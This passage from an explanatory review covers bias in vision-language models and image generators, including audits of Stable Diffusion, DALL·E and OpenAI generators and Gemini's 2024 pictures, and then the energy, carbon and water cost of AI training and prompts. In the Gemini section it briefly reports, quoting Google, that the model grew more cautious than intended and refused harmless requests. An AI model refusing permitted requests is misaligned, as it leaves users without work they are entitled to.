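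Larger chat models that accept pictures also do better in some cases and worse in others. In the test by Rezaei and colleagues, where "unknown" was always the right answer to a question about two people in a picture, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL improved steadily with size, from answering "unknown" 12.9% of the time with 3 billion parameters to 85.2% with 72 billion. InternVL3.5, another open family, gave that answer 56.8% of the time with 8 billion parameters but only 38.4% with 38 billion.

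*Edu-MMBias* (2026), which tests for bias in educational settings, found that bias decreased with size in the LLaVA family. In Qwen3-VL, bias peaked at 8 billion parameters and was lower at 32 billion. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared survey answers with the values that models attribute to people. All four sizes of InternVL3 reversed the relationship between socioeconomic status and attitudes to authority, and their overall agreement with the surveys showed no strong trend from 1 billion to 38 billion parameters.

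Developers may train different sizes of a chat model differently, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size. A sparse InternVL3.5 model, which uses only a small part of its 30 billion parameters at a time, answered "unknown" 78.5% of the time, about twice as often as the 38-billion-parameter version. A model's size therefore gives little indication of the harm it may do, so a buyer has to test the particular model.

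### Choosing the data

Developers can also change which data they use, such as by filtering image-text pairs by CLIP similarity, as LAION did. Wang and colleagues used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to select 5 billion English pairs from their collection. They compared a model trained on these pairs with one trained on a random English sample of the same size, so the loss of other languages could not explain the difference between the models.

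Training on the filtered data improved results on Western-oriented tests such as ImageNet but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity. A second filter, trained on the researchers' own multilingual data, also harmed cultural coverage. These results fit the earlier finding that CLIP filters discard more pages from non-Western countries. A developer who chooses a filter by its effect on ImageNet results may therefore make the model worse for people whose homes, food and landmarks rarely appear in ImageNet.

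Giving rare data more weight worked better. Seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Maori, together made up 0.8% of the collection. Wang and colleagues raised each to 1% of the training examples and drew the other 93% from the original mixture. Performance improved significantly in the seven languages and fell slightly in common languages, and the average over all languages rose.

For Bengali, this meant about nine times as many examples, nearly the increase a tenfold larger dataset would give, without collecting new data. The method has limits for the rarest languages. Maori was 0.001% of the data, or about 1 million pairs, so training on 100 billion examples with this method would repeat each Maori pair about a thousand times.

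Sarridis and colleagues favour careful selection too, and attribute a 25-point difference in worst-group accuracy to it. But their results vary greatly with the datasets one compares. These are averages over the models trained on each dataset, with the datasets classified as the paper classifies them:

| Dataset | Selection | Worst group, hair | Worst group, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Curated | 78.0% | 78.7% |
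| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Unfiltered | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| DataComp-1B | Filtered | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 52.7% | 62.0% |

The 25-point difference is between the first two datasets in the car test. In the hair test, they are practically equal. For the other two datasets, filtering has a large advantage in the hair test and none in the car test. The models trained on each dataset also differ in design, so the averages do not isolate the effect of selection. Good selection probably helps, but the 25-point difference does not show how much it would help any group of people.

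Ghate and colleagues were more pessimistic about filtering. Models trained on DFN data, which a neural network selects for quality, had association scores 0.61 standard deviations higher than models trained on Conceptual 12M, a small dataset whose makers replaced people's names with "person". Models trained on other large datasets scored about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations higher than the Conceptual 12M models. In the comparison by Sarridis and colleagues, however, DFN-5B, the larger of the DFN datasets, had the highest average worst-group accuracy on hair, at 86.2%.

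These results can both be true. To do well on blond men, an encoder has to represent hair colour clearly enough that gender does not override it, but it can do that and still place pictures of one group closer to pleasant words than pictures of another. A filter that keeps accurate, descriptive captions could strengthen both the representation of hair colour and the biased association, because those captions give the model clearer evidence about hair and about whatever social patterns they contain.

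However, the figure of 0.61 is weaker evidence that DFN strengthens harmful associations than it seems. Eight of the 26 tests behind it are harmless comparisons of flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, and more accurate models had higher scores on them. In the tests on race, association scores rose with accuracy only when pictures represented both the groups and the pleasant or unpleasant concepts. Part of DFN's high score may therefore reflect a better model rather than greater prejudice.

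### Rare things and common associations

One way to reconcile these findings is that more data teaches a model about things it has rarely seen but leaves its associations as they are. A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose that a share $p$ of the pictures captioned with some word show women, and a learner estimates that share from $n$ pictures. The typical error of its estimate is

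$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If women appear in 90% of the pictures captioned "nurse", an estimate of that share has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 pictures and 0.3 points with 10,000. More pictures bring the estimate closer to 90%, and there is no reason to expect it to move towards 50%. But a word that appears only a few times in a small dataset becomes learnable as the dataset grows. CLIP does more than estimate proportions, but the results for Bengali and for gender in Google's experiment fit this explanation well.

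By the same formula, though, a larger dataset should reveal faint stereotypes that a smaller one leaves in the noise. If 52% of the pictures with another word show women, the error with 100 pictures is 5 percentage points, which hides the difference from an even split. With 10,000 pictures, the error falls to half a point and the difference is clear.

Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, used human ratings of faces to test whether 43 CLIP models reproduce people's impressions. Impressions of traits that nobody can see, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, appeared only in the models trained on the largest dataset. The more people agreed about an impression, the more strongly the models reproduced it. Dataset size also predicted how closely a model's overall pattern of impressions resembled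 that of people.

A face is not evidence of trustworthiness, so a model that agrees more closely with human raters about who looks trustworthy is copying their shared prejudice more closely. Greater scale may therefore add stereotypes even as it improves coverage. Strong associations remain, and weak ones may emerge because subtle stereotypes are rare patterns that take a lot of data to learn.

This account explains the LAION results less well, because it predicts a gradual sharpening, whereas the share of Black men labelled criminals rose more than fivefold in one design and fell in two others. The cause may be the differences in filtering and training time, or the test itself, in which a small change in similarity can move many portraits from one label to another. Repeated training runs at each dataset size would help separate these explanations.

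The income gap is a more serious exception. Training on a hundred times as much data raised the largest model's accuracy on objects from the poorest homes only from 32.3% to 34.1%, although these objects are rare on the web and would be expected to benefit from scale as Bengali did. A likely reason is that even a very large crawl contains few useful captions for them. A larger crawl includes more Bengali captions because Bengali speakers write them, but a family that uses leaves as toilet paper probably hasn't posted a labelled photograph of them, and captions on other pictures of leaves don't mention that use.

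The 2021 prediction that size would not bring diversity was therefore too pessimistic about rare languages. Bengali stayed at about 0.1% of the data, but the middle-sized model became almost four times as good at finding the right caption. The prediction has been much more accurate for stereotypes and for the poorest households. Richards and colleagues' retraining on Dollar Street suggests that well-chosen photographs may help those households more than further web crawling.

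## Image generators and systems in use

Image generators show users a model's associations more directly than classifiers do. Someone who asks for "a photo of a nurse" gets an image of a person with a particular gender, age and skin colour, though the request mentioned none of these. OpenAI says people make more than 3 billion images a week with its models (*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*, 2026).

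### The first audits

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) tested Stable Diffusion with prompts beginning "A photo of the face of", generating 100 images for each. The prompts covered ten descriptions, such as "an attractive person" and "a thug", and ten occupations, without mentioning race or gender. Images of attractive people had features like pale skin and blue eyes, while those of poor people and thugs showed dark skin, and those of terrorists showed brown faces and beards.

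To compare the occupations with US labour statistics, the researchers classified the generated faces with CLIP. They averaged its embeddings of real portraits for each group of people who had identified themselves as White, Black or Asian, and assigned each generated face to the group with the closest average. They used the same method to classify faces as women or men. By this measure, 99% of the software developers were White, compared with 56% of real ones in the United States, and all the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were women. CLIP is an awkward choice for this task, because it is also part of Stable Diffusion and has social associations of its own. It might classify an ambiguous face as White partly because the picture looks like a software developer.

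The generator reversed the real racial pattern for cooks and chefs. In the United States, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are White, but most of the generated cooks were not White and most of the generated chefs were. Bianchi and colleagues think the images reflect the jobs' prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Most pictures of "a white poor person" still showed darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes, and a request for an African man and his mansion produced a simple hut. These examples show what the model could not do, but they are poor evidence of how often such failures happen, because Bianchi and colleagues chose them for being striking.

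*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) covers 146 occupations and three image generators, DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. To avoid assigning a gender or race to people who don't exist, the researchers generated 2,040 portraits from 68 prompts that combined words for gender and ethnicity, and had a computer sort the portraits into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then matched each picture of a worker to a cluster and counted how many fell into clusters where "woman" was among the most common words in the prompts.

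This table compares those shares with the real workforce, after ranking the occupations by their share of women and dividing them into fifths:

| Occupations | Women among US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

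Averaged over all five groups, women's share was 39% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 18% for DALL·E 2. A second method, which counted how often automatic captions mentioned a woman and not a man, gave 38% and 20%, so the totals are fairly reliable. Black people were also underrepresented. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers, they make up 22.1% of the real workforce, but the matching clusters contained only 16.8% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4.5% of those from DALL·E 2.

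On average, all three generators showed too few women, even in mostly female occupations. This general shortage was most of the problem, and it was worst in occupations where real women and men are about equally common. The usual term, "amplification", fits these results only partly, because a generator that exaggerated every imbalance would over-represent women in mostly female occupations. The averages can still hide individual jobs, such as nursing, where every picture shows a woman.

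High correlations with labour statistics can also mislead, because a generator can show more women in the jobs that employ more women and still get the proportions wrong. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports correlations of 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion between the share of women in a job and the share in generated pictures of it. But of 43 occupations, the share in the pictures was within five percentage points of the real one for only eight with DALL·E 2 and seven with Stable Diffusion.

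### Generators in 2025 and 2026

That pattern still appears in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), which found a correlation of 0.87 between the gender split in generated pictures and US labour data over about 75 professions. The pictures showed 8.5 percentage points more men than global labour data in one category of profession, and 2.9 points fewer in another. The second figure has a standard deviation of 17.7 points, so the pictures must have shown more men than the labour data in many professions in that category.

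OpenAI published its own comparison when it built a new generator into ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives these results for prompts about one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person":

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
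| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |

The new generator's pictures were more varied overall, but East Asian people appeared in them less often. A single diversity score would not show this decline, because the rise in pictures of Black people outweighs it. For more than half of the prompts, all 20 pictures still showed the same gender.

An outside test a year later found a much higher share of White people in images from a newer OpenAI model. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image four prompts, 400 times each: "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone". An automatic classifier labelled 96.9% of the people in OpenAI's images and 95.9% of those in Google's as White. It labelled none of the 1,600 people in Google's images as Black.

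The two models had opposite gender defaults, with Google's producing 93.7% women and OpenAI's 70.6% men. Small changes in wording also had a large effect on OpenAI's output, which was 0.8% women for "a human being" and 72.5% for "someone". The old complaint that a generic person is always a man therefore no longer applies to at least one major generator, though a default of almost only young White women isn't much more inclusive.

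The figures of 67% and 97% White for OpenAI's generators, measured a year apart, are not directly comparable because the two tests used different prompts and classifiers. Balestrio also sent requests directly through the companies' programming interfaces, whereas a chat product may add its own instructions. Balestrio's classifier, DeepFace, had produced gender counts for LAION-5B that differed from FairFace's by ten points or more, but an error of that size would not explain a result above 95%.

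In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) prompted three generators with surnames, places and occupations, using 50 variants of each, and compared the people in the pictures with public demographic data. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented White people the most and gave people lighter and more uniform skin. It also had the largest disparity for Black people when the prompt contained a surname or a place.

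All these audits depend on a view of what mix of people the images should show. Matching labour statistics would keep women at 7.5% in the most male-dominated jobs, while equal shares would misrepresent almost every real workplace. OpenAI says there is no single correct balance and that it eventually wants results to suit the user's location. That is sensible for someone in Lagos who asks for a doctor, but it would make the model's performance harder for outsiders to check. Users' judgments are a possible alternative. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) collected such judgments on five generators and found that standard bias measures only partly agreed with them.

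Counting people also doesn't show how the generator portrays them. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 27 generators draw people of 14 racial, ethnic and national groups in eight jobs. Three automatic attractiveness scores differed on which group ranked highest, but all three ranked faces from prompts with "Black", "Ethiopian" or "Nigerian" lowest.

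The scoring programs could themselves be biased, so Alvero and colleagues also compared generated faces with photographs. If $G$ is the average score of a group's generated faces and $P$ that of its photographs, they computed

$$D=(G_{\text{White}}-P_{\text{White}})-(G_{\text{Black}}-P_{\text{Black}})$$

If a program gives every White face the same bonus, that bonus is added to both terms in the first bracket and cancels out. $D$ was still 0.73 standard deviations on the main score, and 0.69 and 0.45 on the others, so the generators seem to flatter White people more than Black people. But the bonus would not cancel out if it were larger for polished synthetic pictures than for ordinary photographs.

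### Adding diversity to the request

Companies can make pictures more varied without retraining the generator, commonly by rewriting the prompt. Software between the user and the generator turns "a doctor" into, say, "a South Asian woman who is a doctor", and picks a different description next time. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for making the people in DALL·E 2's images more diverse, but did not say how it worked. Luccioni and colleagues note that many outsiders suspected hidden additions to the prompt. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) later saw OpenAI internally change the prompts they had entered.

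A simple model shows both the appeal of rewriting and its main danger. Suppose the generator by itself shows group $g$ in a share $p_g$ of its pictures. The software rewrites a share $r$ of requests and names the group in a share $q_g$ of those. If the generator follows every instruction, the group's new share is

$$p'_g=(1-r)\,p_g+r\,q_g$$

If 2% of generated doctors are Black, and the software rewrites 60% of requests and specifies Black people in a quarter of those, that share rises to about 16%. The same rule would make 15% of the American Founding Fathers Black, when the correct share is zero. The software therefore has to recognise when the request or its historical context already determines what people should look like.

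Rewriting prompts can also overcorrect. Hammad and Sowah's small study found that DALL·E 3 favoured women, whereas OpenAI measured 86% men in the same model's output. Different prompts or versions of the hidden software could explain the contradiction, but outsiders cannot easily tell which.

Adding words to a prompt will not remove stereotypes that those words don't address. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL·E's safeguards produced pictures of workers with a range of skin tones and genders, but houses still looked more worn in pictures of African men than in pictures of American men. When they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the visibly disabled people in the picture appeared to be listening to someone else. When they replaced "disabled" with "blonde", the picture showed the woman leading the meeting.

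### Gemini in February 2024

Google added a feature for generating pictures of people to its chatbot Gemini in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) reports that Gemini often did not fulfil requests for pictures of White people. Critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*), and the company paused the feature.

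Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but that the tuning had failed to account for requests that clearly should not get a range. He also wrote that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable", according to Semafor.

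The explanation fits the pictures, since a rule that ignores context would produce these mistakes. But "tuning" could mean rewriting prompts, further training or both, and Raghavan did not say which. He also did not explain why testing before the launch had missed errors as obvious as those in the pictures of the Founding Fathers.

In a letter, the Office of Senator Lummis asked whether Google would commit to putting factual accuracy above ideological viewpoints in future models. A US executive order in the Federal Register (2025) cites the altered images of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, without naming Gemini, and attributes them to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. The critics are right that Google's choice to show a range of people led to false pictures. The case is weaker evidence against the aim of showing a range of people, because a varied set of football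 players, Raghavan's own example, misleads nobody about history, and most generators show a narrow range of people unless corrected.

OpenAI has since tested for this kind of error by checking whether the people in pictures for prompts like "The founding fathers" had the expected characteristics. It reported scores of 92% for DALL·E 3 and 97% for 4o image generation. But one of the prompts was "A stereotypical Indian person", which a model could only get right by drawing the stereotype.

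### Effects on viewers and job candidates

Biased pictures do harm beyond the offence they cause if they change what people believe or decide. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes four experiments in which participants looked at six generated pictures, answered questions about each, and then answered a general question. Some saw pictures from ordinary Stable Diffusion XL, which in one experiment were all of men and in another all of bearded Middle Eastern men. Others saw pictures from a more inclusive version, which in the first of these experiments showed equal numbers of women and men. For comparison, 135 other people answered each general question without seeing any pictures.

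The inclusive pictures reduced bias on all four questions, and the ordinary ones increased it on three. This is direct evidence that generated pictures can shift answers in either direction. But participants answered right after looking at the pictures, so the shift may fade within hours, and six similar pictures in a row is more concentrated exposure than most people get. The experiments also provide little evidence about how people treat others afterwards.

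Alvero and colleagues had 570 American adults assess applicants for a customer service job. Each participant rated 12 realistic applications with ordinary photographs, with eight others mixed in. Depending on the participant's group, those eight had ordinary photographs, lightly retouched versions of them, or AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. The written qualifications were the same for all three groups.

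Participants who saw the AI-generated faces would have invited an average of 72.5% of the 12 candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who saw only ordinary photographs. The first group also rated the candidates as slightly less trustworthy and less suitable for the job. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

The researchers registered their analysis in advance, which makes the result more credible, though two of the three effects only just passed the usual threshold for significance. They picked unusually attractive generated faces, rated 5.75 out of 7 on average against 2.99 for the real ones, so ordinary generated pictures may have a smaller effect or none. The cause could be the faces' attractiveness, their artificial polish or the different mix of people. Most importantly for under-represented groups, the reported effect is an average over all the candidates, so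 it does not show that Black candidates lost more than White ones, even though the generators flatter White faces more.

Interviews can also show what viewers notice. One participant in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) feared that generators would spread the idea that a non-Hispanic White man is the ideal. Such worries are evidence that people recognise and dislike the bias, but not that it has changed anyone's beliefs.

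### Tracing an injury to a model

Showing that a model injured a particular person is much harder, because it requires identifying the person and the output, then showing that the person would have fared better without it. Incident databases do not always require this evidence. One includes a Bloomberg investigation that used Stable Diffusion to generate 300 pictures of workers for each of 14 jobs. The pictures did contain stereotypes, but Bloomberg's warning that police sketches from a biased generator could lead to wrongful convictions described a hypothetical harm. The number of database entries therefore cannot be used as a count of injured people.

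In other cases, the link between the model and the harm varies in strength. Gemini undisputedly made the pictures in its case, and the known harms are offence and false history. The GPT-4o app clearly gave blind users wrong medicine doses, but a wrong answer injures someone only if they act on it. The chest X-ray study used existing images, so the missed diagnoses it found could not delay anyone's treatment.

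Experiments show that CLIP's associations carry over into the images it retrieves, but commercial image search engines also use other information, such as the text on a page and what people click. The experiments therefore suggest that biased results are likely when a search engine uses CLIP, but they don't prove that CLIP caused any particular result.

People affected by content moderation and hiring systems see even less of how they work. A user whose photograph is removed gets a notice at most, and a rejected applicant learns only the outcome. Neither learns which model scored the picture or whether a person made the final decision. Identity checks usually depend on specialised face-recognition models, so a false match, though serious, is usually not evidence about image-language models.

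Bias is harder to study and trace in closed systems. Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether DALL·E 2's interface was altering their prompts, or whether they were using the same model on different days. A product may also combine an encoder from one company, a language model from another and a filter from a third, so a biased result does not show which part caused it.

Companies generally have no legal duty to tell the public that an image model insulted someone or worked badly for a group, and they can stop publishing figures at any time. In 2025, OpenAI reported the gender, race and skin tone of the people in its generated images. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) contain no such figures. The newer card reports that 0.36% of prompts designed to produce hateful images succeeded. That figure measures how well OpenAI blocks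 deliberate attempts to make hateful images, not whom the generator draws when a user asks for a doctor.

Individual complaints are weak evidence that a system treats one group worse than another, because any system makes some mistakes with people in every group. Comparing error rates between groups over thousands of real decisions would be much more informative, but usually only the company that runs the product has the records.

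## Energy, carbon and water: what has been measured

"Stochastic Parrots" cites an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one training procedure, taken from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). Researchers at Google, which had run the procedure, later estimated 3.2 tonnes. Both teams used nearly the same formula, so the difference came from their inputs. Many later disagreements about AI's footprint are also about inputs, or about which parts of the process to count.

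### From chip-hours to tonnes

A footprint calculation starts with the chips that train or run a model, usually GPUs. If $H$ is the total number of chip-hours and $p$ is a chip's average power in kilowatts, the electricity used is

$$E=H\times p\times s\times \text{PUE}$$

The factor $s$ adds the rest of the computing equipment, such as memory and fans. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.2 means 20% extra for cooling and other overhead. Carbon and water then follow:

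$$\text{carbon}=E\,c+H\,m\qquad\qquad \text{water}=E\,(w_{\text{cooling}}+w_{\text{power}})$$

Here $c$ is the carbon intensity of the grid in kilograms per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and $m$ is each chip-hour's share of the emissions from making the hardware. The two $w$ terms are the litres of water that the data centre's cooling system and the power stations consume per kWh. "Carbon" normally includes other greenhouse gases, converted to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

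*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives all these inputs for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base version with 32 billion parameters took 1.12 million GPU-hours. The published totals imply an average of about 647 watts per GPU, which comes to 725,000 kWh for all the GPUs. Multiplying by 1.74 for the other equipment and 1.2 for the data centre gives 1.51 million kWh.

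The Texas data centre's electricity had a carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh, so the run emitted 503 tonnes. Power stations consumed 1.29 litres of water per kWh, or 1.95 million litres in total. The data centre's cooling system recirculates its water, so it added nothing to that total. Manufacturing the GPUs adds about 15 tonnes of emissions, at 0.013 kg per GPU-hour, but this is a rough estimate because GPU makers do not publish their emissions.

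### Why 284 tonnes became 3.2

The 284 tonnes were for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out thousands of network designs. Google's search took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step was run on a full-size translation model using eight GPUs, which would have taken 274,120 hours at about 1.5 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.58, that comes to 656,000 kWh, or 284 tonnes at the average emissions rate for American electricity.

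Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues explained in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that Google had in fact searched with a smaller model. This cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and processing an eighth as much data per step cut it by another factor of eight. Together these reduce the estimate 18.7-fold, to 15.2 tonnes. Google's own chips did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as the GPUs in the estimate, and its data centre had a PUE of 1.10. That brings the figure down to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original.

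Only the factor of 18.7 corrects a mistake. The remaining factor of about five reflects Google's equipment, whereas Strubell and colleagues had estimated emissions for an average American data centre. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the details needed for a correct estimate were scattered across several parts of the original paper on the search. The mistake does not affect the $150,000 that "Stochastic Parrots" quotes for the same search, because Strubell and colleagues calculated that figure separately, using the hours on Google's chips, which they had almost exactly right.

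The correction also addressed newspaper reports that training one AI model emits as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Those reports misread an estimate for an architecture search, which developers do not repeat for every model. According to Patterson and colleagues, using the design from this search saved 48.5 tonnes when Google trained its chatbot Meena, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

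Jeff Dean, who had complained that the "Stochastic Parrots" draft ignored gains in efficiency, co-wrote the correction. The same paper estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) and emitted 552 tonnes. The estimate of 284 tonnes was therefore far too high for the search, but it was only about half the estimated emissions from training GPT-3, one of the largest models that "Stochastic Parrots" discussed.

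The correction's acknowledgements credit Strubell with suggesting the data on large models. She and others later wrote in *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) that the press had taken an estimate meant for specialists out of context, and that the emissions developers report for newer models typically exceed it. Meta, for example, reported 11,390 tonnes for a family of Llama 3 models, 40 times the disputed figure. This is a fair defence of the original concern, but it does not address the mistake about the size of the model.

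### BLOOM, the first detailed account

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. An international group of more than a thousand researchers built it on a French public supercomputer. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, counted more than the electricity for the training computation:

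| Source of emissions | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Electricity for active computing | 24.7 |
| Electricity for idle equipment, network and cooling | 14.6 |
| Manufacturing the servers and GPUs | 11.2 |
| Total | 50.5 |

The usual method would have reported only the first row, about half the total. The electricity figures may be somewhat high. For active computing, the researchers assumed that every GPU drew its maximum of 400 watts, which probably already includes the power it draws when idle. They measured 200 kilowatts for the whole system during training, which over roughly 2,820 hours gives emissions of 32 tonnes, not the 39 in the first two rows.

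BLOOM's emissions were low mainly because the French grid emits only 57 grams per kWh. At the US average carbon intensity that Patterson and colleagues assumed for GPT-3, generating the electricity in the first row would have emitted 186 tonnes. Meta's OPT, a model of similar size, used a quarter less electricity than BLOOM but emitted almost three times as much. A carbon figure alone therefore does not show whether a developer used energy sparingly.

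Outsiders estimating a model's training emissions can easily get the training location wrong. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates emissions from whatever details are public, and its figure for BLOOM was 220 tonnes because it assumed a location and electricity mix different from the real ones. The same method gives about 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4. That is close to another published estimate, but OpenAI has not released a measurement to check either against.

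### Development and reasoning

Developers run many experiments before the final training run. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, attributes only about 37% of the project's computing emissions to final training. For Olmo 3, the share was much smaller:

| Part of the Olmo 3 project | Carbon (tonnes) | Water (million litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 | 2.5 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 2,757 | 10.7 |
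| Generating training data | 675 | 2.6 |
| Manufacturing hardware | 172 | 0.04 |
| Total | 4,251 | 15.9 |

Experiments and failed runs took 82% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours, not counting data generation. Reporting only the final runs, as most developers do if they report anything, would understate the computing about fivefold. Morrison and colleagues cite a financial analysis in which final runs account for only 10% to 23% of research computing costs at three major AI companies, so the pattern probably holds for much larger models too. Some of the experiments and failed runs also benefit later models, so attributing all of them to Olmo 3 may slightly overstate its share.

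The study also compares ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them attempt problems many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. After the shared base training, the reasoning version of the larger Olmo model took 98,464 kWh to train, 17 times the 5,659 kWh for the ordinary version. Generating the attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, used 87% of the reasoning version's energy.

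Despite the factor of 17, 98,464 kWh is only about 6.5% of the energy used to train the base model. The difference would matter more at a company that does much more of this kind of training. Reasoning models also write long answers, which take energy every time a user asks a question.

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Google researchers, argues that total training emissions would fall if the whole field adopted four efficient practices. But emissions from training the largest models have risen. Training the biggest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 emitted 8,930 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 16 times the estimate for GPT-3.

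### What one prompt uses

A widely repeated claim is that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours (Wh), ten times as much as a Google search. *Misinformation by Omission* traces it to a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. A researcher combined this remark with Google's 2009 figure for the energy used by a search to get 3 Wh. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use in 2025, 53 repeated either the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison.

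Measured energy use per request varies widely with the model and how busy it is. The BLOOM researchers ran their model on 16 GPUs for 18 days. It answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 Wh per request, but roughly three quarters of that energy went to keeping the model loaded and ready. A busy service spreads this overhead over many more requests and processes several at once.

Google measured its own service in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In May 2025, the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. The energy figure covers the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines held in reserve and the data centre's overhead. A narrower method like those in earlier studies gives 0.10 Wh for the same prompt. According to Google, the median prompt's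 energy fell 33-fold in a year and its carbon emissions 44-fold.

These figures from Elsworth and colleagues are among the best any large company has published, but they cover only text prompts and exclude training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. Because they are medians, multiplying them by the number of prompts does not give the totals, which could be much higher if a minority of prompts involve long documents or long reasoning. A change in what people ask could also account for some of the 33-fold fall.

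The carbon figure is market-based, meaning Google subtracts clean energy it has bought. *Misinformation by Omission*, published two months earlier, argues that this method lets companies greatly under-report their emissions, and recommends using the carbon intensity of the local grid instead. Google's purchases may help finance new wind and solar farms, but a data centre can still draw power from a gas plant on a windless night.

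Google's water figure includes data-centre cooling but not the water consumed by power stations. At the Texas rate of 1.29 litres per kWh, generating the 0.24 Wh used by a prompt would consume another 0.31 millilitres, more than doubling Google's figure. The total would still be less than a millilitre per prompt.

The French company Mistral reported much higher figures for its Mistral Large 2 model in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). A typical answer of 400 tokens, roughly a page, produced 1.14 grams of emissions and consumed 45 millilitres of water, over 170 times Google's figure for water. Water used at power stations explains only a small part of that gap. Differences in the models, the length of the answers and the treatment of manufacturing may explain more, but the headline numbers do not allow a fair comparison of the two companies.

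Training Mistral AI's model and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.3 millilitres of water, but he did not explain what those figures include.

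### Pictures

Most published measurements are for text models, but the figures used to estimate GPT-3's energy use and emissions also allow a rough estimate for CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP's largest transformer version for 12 days on 256 chips of the type it used for GPT-3. If power per chip, data-centre overhead and carbon intensity were the same as for GPT-3, this training would have used about 27,000 kWh and emitted 11 or 12 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly 2% of the estimates for GPT-3. Experiments and the other versions of CLIP would raise these totals, perhaps several times over.

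For models in use, Luccioni and colleagues list results from AI Energy Score, a project that tests models on standard hardware. These are some of the results per thousand requests, counting only the GPU:

| Model | Task | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Classifying pictures | 0.3 |
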